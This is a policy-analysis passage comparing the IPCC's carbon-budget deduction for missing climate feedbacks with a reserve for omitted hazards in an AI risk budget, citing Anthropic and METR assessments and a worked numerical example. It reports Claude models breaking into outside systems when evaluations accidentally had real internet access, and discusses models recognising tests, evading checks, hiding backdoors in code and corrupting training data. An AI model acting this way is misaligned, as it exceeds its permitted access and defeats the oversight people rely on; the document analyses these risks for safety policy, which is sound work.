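Doubts about the method still matter for a reserve, which should be larger when a finding of low risk comes from a method that often misses high risk. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI model's true risk is high, and that the assessment wrongly flags 5% of low-risk models. If the assessment catches 90% of high-risk models, a result of "low" reduces the 20% chance to about 3%. If it catches only 40%, the same result reduces the chance to about 14%.

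Anthropic has had one unplanned test of its ability to notice problems. During cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration error gave its models access to the real internet while they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic noticed none of this until events at OpenAI, a rival developer, prompted it to look back.

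METR's other reviews found different gaps. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its models at the time posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

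METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on extensive non-public data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. All three reviews accept Anthropic's overall rating but find weaknesses in the company's reasoning or intermediate conclusions. A reserve is meant for this situation, where the central estimate may be right but the evidence cannot rule out something worse.

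### Known omissions and unknown hazards

The most serious objection to using the feedback deduction as a model is that it covers only processes that scientists can name. Processes without an estimate count as zero, so strictly speaking the deduction includes no reserve for unknown processes and provides no method for choosing one.

Much of what an AI assessment omits is already known, though, such as cyberattacks and the acceleration of research before full automation. Anthropic also lists limitations of its own assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The deduction is a good model for this part of the reserve because assessors can estimate such omissions one at a time, as climate scientists did with permafrost, and add them up.

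For hazards that nobody has thought of, the IPCC's treatment of TCRE is a better model. By calling its 90% range only "likely", the IPCC allowed for missing processes without claiming to know what they were.

Anthropic did something similar in August when it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company cited the recent incidents but said its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Mowshowitz agrees with "low" but notes that Anthropic had also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which alone would rule out "very low" for the total. The increase may therefore include less margin than it seems to.

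The size of a reserve for unknown hazards has to come from judgement, informed by what earlier assessments missed. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four serious incidents. That is some evidence, but the sample is tiny, and the scan was designed to find a kind of event that staff already knew about, so it is little guide to other kinds of hazard.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that engineers can estimate the worst that a failed bridge could do, while leading AI developers discuss outcomes as extreme as human extinction and disagree widely about them. If nobody can put a limit on how bad the outcomes could be, it is hard to see how anyone could justify a figure for the remaining hazards.

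One reply is that a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, unlike a budget for expected losses in dollars, does not require a limit on how bad the catastrophe could be, though the probability must still be estimated. Another reply is that leaving out a reserve amounts to estimating the unknown risk at zero. The IPCC's 2013 budgets in effect did this for the permafrost feedback, although almost nobody who studied permafrost believed it was zero. For unknown AI hazards, zero is no better supported than a small positive number. If the plausible range for these hazards extends up to the ceiling, the assessment cannot support a budget yet.

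### What carries over

For an AI risk budget, the way the IPCC presented the deduction is a more useful guide than the deduction's size. Readers of the 2018 report could skip the deduction because it was in a separate column, and readers of the 2021 report could easily overlook how small it was because the headline budget already accounted for it. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by publishing the budget after subtracting the reserve and also showing the reserve on its own line.

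The budget line for the reserve should include the evidence behind the figure and two confidence ratings, one for whether the assessment has missed any risk and one for how much, because a single rating would blur the two. The IPCC has high confidence that permafrost thaw will release carbon but low confidence in how much. Similarly, it is easy to be confident that an AI risk assessment has missed something and very hard to know how much risk that adds.

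Like the IPCC's deduction, an AI reserve should also grow with exposure, because an overlooked hazard has more chances to cause harm when more AI agents work on more important systems. But the IPCC applies its rate only to future warming, even though ground that has already thawed will keep releasing carbon. An AI reserve needs to cover past activity as well, because two of Anthropic's eight pathways, hiding backdoors in code and corrupting the training data of later models, involve delayed harm.

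Volume is also an incomplete measure of exposure. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so a few hours of work by a new model could be riskier than a year of work by an old one. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the "low" rating mainly because of limited capabilities, which makes their agreement less reassuring as models become more capable. A reserve per hour of use would need a higher rate for a more capable model, or a minimum that applies even if the model is rarely used.

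Regular revision is the easiest part to copy, although the IPCC's intervals of three to five years are far too long for AI. Anthropic's August report covered the situation as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz thought even that delay was considerable. A regulator could revise the reserve on fixed dates and after any serious incident or major new model.

Revisions should be able to raise or lower the reserve. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* recommends a ratchet, under which an organisation cuts its risk cap by 10% a year and loosens it only with a justification. That may suit the overall cap, but it is a poor rule for the reserve. The IPCC's deduction for 1.5°C rose from zero to 100 GtCO2 and then fell to 11, and the 2026 simulations of abrupt thaw and fire suggest a value closer to 100 again. A reserve that could only grow would keep every overestimate, and assessors who knew this might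 hesitate to raise it.

### Where the comparison is weak

Missing climate feedbacks partly cancel each other out, which keeps the IPCC's net deduction small. A similarly small reserve in an AI risk budget would be hard to justify, because omitted AI hazards mostly add to one another.

Assessments can overlook protections as well as hazards. By its May review, METR had further evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered, could not automate research in key fields. This evidence supported a lower risk estimate than Anthropic's own evidence did. But overlooked protections can at most reduce the known risk to zero, while overlooked hazards can raise the total many times over. Listing omitted hazards and protections separately would be safer than publishing only the difference between them.

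Errors in an AI assessment are also more likely to share a cause. Anthropic believes its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the checks it relies on, and acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this belief is wrong. Eight equal errors combine to 2.8 times the size of one if they are independent, because their squares add, but to eight times the size of one if they all have the same cause.

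AI also has no counterpart to TCRE, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk each unit of activity adds. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, because AI that improves AI could suddenly produce far more powerful systems.

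Computing power is the obvious substitute, and cloud companies already meter and bill it, but Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm". A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whoever emits it, whereas the same amount of computing could train a weather model or a model capable of expert hacking. Christoph's risk multipliers are meant to correct for this, and banks already use rough risk weights when they set aside capital. However, the multipliers depend on the kind of evaluations that METR found inadequate.

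A reserve set as a share of the ceiling does not require a value for risk per unit of activity, but it does require the known risks to be expressed as numbers. Anthropic's overall ratings are words such as "low", so a reserve cannot be subtracted from them. Developers would first have to publish probabilities, or at least ranges. These would be very uncertain, but they would give reviewers definite estimates to dispute.

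The incentives also differ. IPCC authors don't receive a share of the carbon budget for keeping the deduction small. Developers who divide an AI risk budget among themselves can all take more risk if the reserve shrinks, and they also hold most of the evidence about how large it should be. Carbon markets had a version of this problem when the European Union issued too many permits in the early years of its trading scheme.

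Developers also have some control over how their risk is measured. Anthropic changed the wording of its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons before its August report. The changes may have been improvements, and Mowshowitz's only objection to the new research threshold is that it is harder to parse. But Mowshowitz expects any leading company to adjust a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Developers would face the same pressure to adjust or get around a reserve whenever a valuable new model needed slightly more of the risk budget.

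The best answer is for someone other than the developers to set the reserve before developers know their shares. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* suggests independent testing teams with the authority to block a release, and rules that make development teams bear the consequences of safety failures. Outside access is already improving, since METR saw much more non-public data for its November review than for its October one. Developers' interests may also differ. If a regulator allocates the budget by past activity, an established company might welcome a large reserve that leaves little room for newcomers.

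### A hypothetical example

Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of 1% on the probability of catastrophe from AI over ten years, a hypothetical figure chosen for easy arithmetic. That gives a budget of 100 points, each worth 0.01 percentage points. Adding risks together is accurate enough at probabilities this small.

Assume that the known hazards contribute 2 points per unit of activity, where a unit is a fixed amount of work by AI agents. Assessors estimate the omitted hazards at 0.5 points per unit, with a standard deviation of 1.5. That spread is three times the mean, compared with almost four times for the IPCC's 26 ± 97. The regulator considers three rules for the reserve:

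- A fixed share of 20% of the ceiling, or 20 points.
- A rate of 0.5 points per unit of activity, equal to the mean estimate.
- A rate of 2 points per unit, equal to the mean plus one standard deviation.

When the reserve is a rate per unit of activity, the permitted activity is the ceiling divided by the sum of the known risk and the reserve per unit. Under the second rule, that is 100 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 40 units. The last two columns of the table show the results if better safeguards later halve the known risk to 1 point per unit.

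| Rule | Reserve, points | Activity, units | Reserve after safeguards improve | Activity after safeguards improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed 20% share | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 points per unit | 20 | 40 | 33 | 67 |
| 2 points per unit | 50 | 25 | 67 | 33 |

The fixed share and the lower rate give the same result at first, but they diverge once safeguards improve and developers can do more within the ceiling. Under the fixed share, activity doubles while the reserve stays at 20 points, so the reserve per unit of activity halves. The safeguards have reduced only the known hazards, and the risk from the omitted ones grows with activity.

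Suppose the omitted hazards are twice the mean estimate, at 1 point per unit. The true total is then 120 points under both the fixed share and the lower rate, a fifth above the ceiling. After safeguards improve, it rises to 160 points under the fixed share and 133 under the lower rate. Under the higher rate, the total is 75 points at first and 67 later, both below the ceiling, but this rule initially allows 15 fewer units of useful work than the other two.

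Developers in the example would gain from a smaller reserve. If they persuaded the regulator to halve the fixed share to 10 points, they could do 45 units of work instead of 40.

The third rule's extra standard deviation suits a carbon budget better than an AI risk budget. A temperature limit is in degrees, so a wider spread in the feedbacks raises the chance of exceeding it. The AI ceiling, however, is itself a probability. If the omitted hazards are equally likely to add nothing or 2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, they add 1 point overall, the same as if everyone were certain of 1 point. The mean is therefore the correct reserve for a ceiling on the overall probability, and the extra standard deviation is an optional safety margin.

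That holds only if the mean includes the small chance of a very large risk. A normal distribution with these values would give a 37% chance that the omitted hazards make the world safer, which makes little sense. A lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero and has a long upper tail, would put the median at 0.16 points per unit. Assessors who reported this typical value instead of the mean would set aside less than a third of what they should.

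On these assumptions, the best starting point is the rate per unit at the mean, with a fixed minimum in case a more capable model is dangerous even at low use. If a regulator suspected that the assessors' methods would miss a higher risk, as METR suspected of Anthropic's methods, it would have a reason to raise the mean itself.
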